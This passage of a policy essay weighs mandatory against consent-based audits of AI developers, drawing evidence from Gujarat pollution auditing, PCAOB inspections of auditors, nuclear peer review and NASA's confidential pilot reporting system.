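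The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant came under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. For boiler smoke, auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

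Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This finding is less certain than the one about reporting, because the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

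Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed. They found some evidence that the bonus mattered, because reported pollution jumped when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take higher pay without reporting honestly if nobody repeated the measurements, for example, and a plant that chose its own auditor would still reward leniency.

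About 30 percent of the plants filed no report in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. Some had shut or claimed that the law didn't cover them, and others risked closure. Some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants were more likely not to file under the old rules. A legal duty therefore didn't end the silent exits in the example of 200 firms. A regulator also has to keep a list of who should report and pursue those that don't.

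More frequent inspections may bring little improvement. In a separate experiment at the same time, the researchers had the regulator inspect some Gujarat plants more often, and these plants complied with the law only slightly more. Inspectors already focused on the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to plants where there was less to find.

The Gujarat evidence applies most directly to AI developers' records that a second team can check. A regulator could have that team rerun a developer's safety tests on the same checkpoint, or draw a fresh sample from its incident log, and pay the original auditor partly for accuracy. An auditor's judgement about whether training had taught a model to deceive would be much harder to check, because two competent teams could disagree. Paying auditors to agree with the second team might teach them to guess what that team will say.

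The size of the effect almost certainly won't carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's plants could choose among dozens of auditing firms, some of which sold reports very cheaply, while METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and publishes its disagreements with developers. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors should stay with a client for longer than a year if learning its books is expensive, as it would be for an AI auditor who needs weeks to understand a developer's training systems.

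### Auditors beyond the reach of American inspectors

Some governments, including China's until 2022, blocked American inspections of local accounting firms. Researchers could therefore compare auditors who faced possible inspection with others who did similar work without that prospect.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. All three differences suggest that auditors open to inspection were more willing to deliver bad news.

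Governments did not decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, so some other difference between countries could explain the effect. Two of Lamoreaux's findings make this less likely. He saw no difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspections began, and the effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in those without one.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied the same auditors' other clients, which were not listed in the United States, in a 55-country sample. A first inspection improved these audits too, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only on the files inspectors were likely to read.

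Other evidence is less favourable. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) concludes that inspections probably improve audits of internal controls by prompting auditors to correct their mistakes. But it also cites earlier research that found little sign of an effect from adverse inspection reports, and it gives good reasons why inspections might fail. Inspectors don't choose files at random, so correcting the faults they find may not improve the rest of a firm's work. A firm that becomes stricter also has to charge more and criticise clients more often, and either could lead a client to dismiss it. Random assignment in Gujarat was meant to solve this second problem.

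These studies looked at inspections of auditors, so the results support the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for a public body to oversee AI auditors. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if inspectors examined developers directly. An accountant who fears inspection can issue another warning about a client, but it is harder to predict how a developer would change its training logs.

### The best argument for consent

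An inspector with legal powers can demand any document she knows to ask for. She may still miss a problem that nobody wrote down, or one buried in a million pages, unless someone who knows about it decides to tell her. The strongest argument for consent-based audits is that people are more candid with a reviewer who is there to help than with one who can punish them. The best-known examples come from American nuclear plants and airlines.

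#### Peer review of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. That December, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and review one another's plants.

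INPO's teams include staff from other plants and visit each site roughly every two years. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. The owner receives the report in confidence, but chief executives also learn one another's grades, which can be embarrassing. An experienced operator can notice bad habits that break no rule, such as a crew's failure to question odd readings. A government inspector might notice this too but have no violation to cite, and the crew would have more reason to be careful around him.

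Embarrassment did not work at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised management for years without getting the owner to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner a damning letter, and its top executives soon left. INPO's reviewers had understood much of the problem before the shutdown, but the regulator's power was needed to force a change.

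The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, so a company can't escape scrutiny by not cooperating with INPO. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court was concerned that companies would stop sharing such information if the government released it. Publicity can discourage sharing in this way, but this matters only for information that the government has no power to demand, or would struggle to obtain in as useful a form.

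AI developers have less reason to help one another than nuclear companies did. Most American nuclear companies in 1979 did not compete for customers because they had regional monopolies, and another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A serious AI incident might also hurt the whole industry, but a developer that explained how it had fixed a training problem could be helping a direct rival. INPO's record therefore suggests, but does not show, that peer review would make AI developers candid.

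#### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood the controller's clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

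The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such incidents in 1975, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, may call the author with questions, and then remove anything that would identify the people involved. They issue warnings about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

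A pilot who reports a mistake also gains some protection. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it generally won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was unintentional, she reported it within ten days, and she hadn't committed another violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system has collected more than two million reports. Many describe near misses that an inspector would never have heard about. They can also include the pilot's own explanation for a mistake, such as tiredness or a confusing chart, whereas an enforcement file might show only that the aircraft was at the wrong altitude.

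Pilots' reports can't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to send them. Pilots may also report most often when they think the FAA has already noticed. They value the promise of leniency because the FAA could otherwise punish them, so much of the reporting system's appeal depends on the FAA's compulsory powers.

The pilot also doesn't need her airline's permission to report. The equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who could report a training mistake to an outside body without asking her managers. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI chooses which employees the auditor may interview. The aviation system is evidence for protecting individuals who speak up, but it gives much less support to letting firms refuse an audit. A law could require audits and also protect engineers who report mistakes.

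Consent may still have helped METR in August, when it found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming. But this is one example, with no mandatory audit to compare it with, and employees might have been just as helpful under a legal duty that protected them from punishment.

### Does compulsion only produce minimal compliance?

A firm that has to submit to an audit might do only what the law requires. Under Gujarat's old rules, plants bought the cheapest report that would satisfy the regulator. In a milder example from aviation, some countries stopped releasing full summary reports once a one-page chart became the required minimum.

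A legislature sets the minimum access for a mandatory audit, while the developer can set it for a voluntary one. A developer that wants credit for inviting an auditor can offer one training run, a short visit and interviews with employees it has approved. Its minimum could be higher than a legislature's, especially if it wants to impress customers or expects a law soon. But the developer could also lower it when money is short or the results are bad, which is when outsiders would most want to see the records.

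In the Gujarat experiment, the legal duty stayed the same, but audits became much more truthful once plants lost control of the auditor and someone checked the readings. So the old audits had been poor because of how the state ran them, and dropping the requirement would not have improved them. The experiment suggests that minimal compliance is a serious danger when a law requires only a document, but matters less if an inspector can test whether the document is true.

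A duty to hand over incident reports could discourage engineers from writing them. Protected confidential reporting would give an inspector a second source to compare with the official log.

Suppose engineers confidentially report 40 training incidents in a year. An inspector uses her legal powers to search a random sample of the developer's records and finds 30 incidents, 20 of which the engineers had reported. If the engineers were equally likely to report incidents elsewhere, their 40 reports are about two-thirds of a total of about 60. Roughly 10 incidents were therefore neither reported by the engineers nor found by the inspector.

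The estimate would be too low if engineers and inspectors both tended to notice the most obvious incidents, and neither method would find an incident that left no trace and that nobody recognised. But an inspector could not make even this rough estimate from confidential reports alone, because she would have no independent sample to compare them with. Searching the records alone might give her a good count of the incidents that were written down, but engineers could tell her about those that were not.
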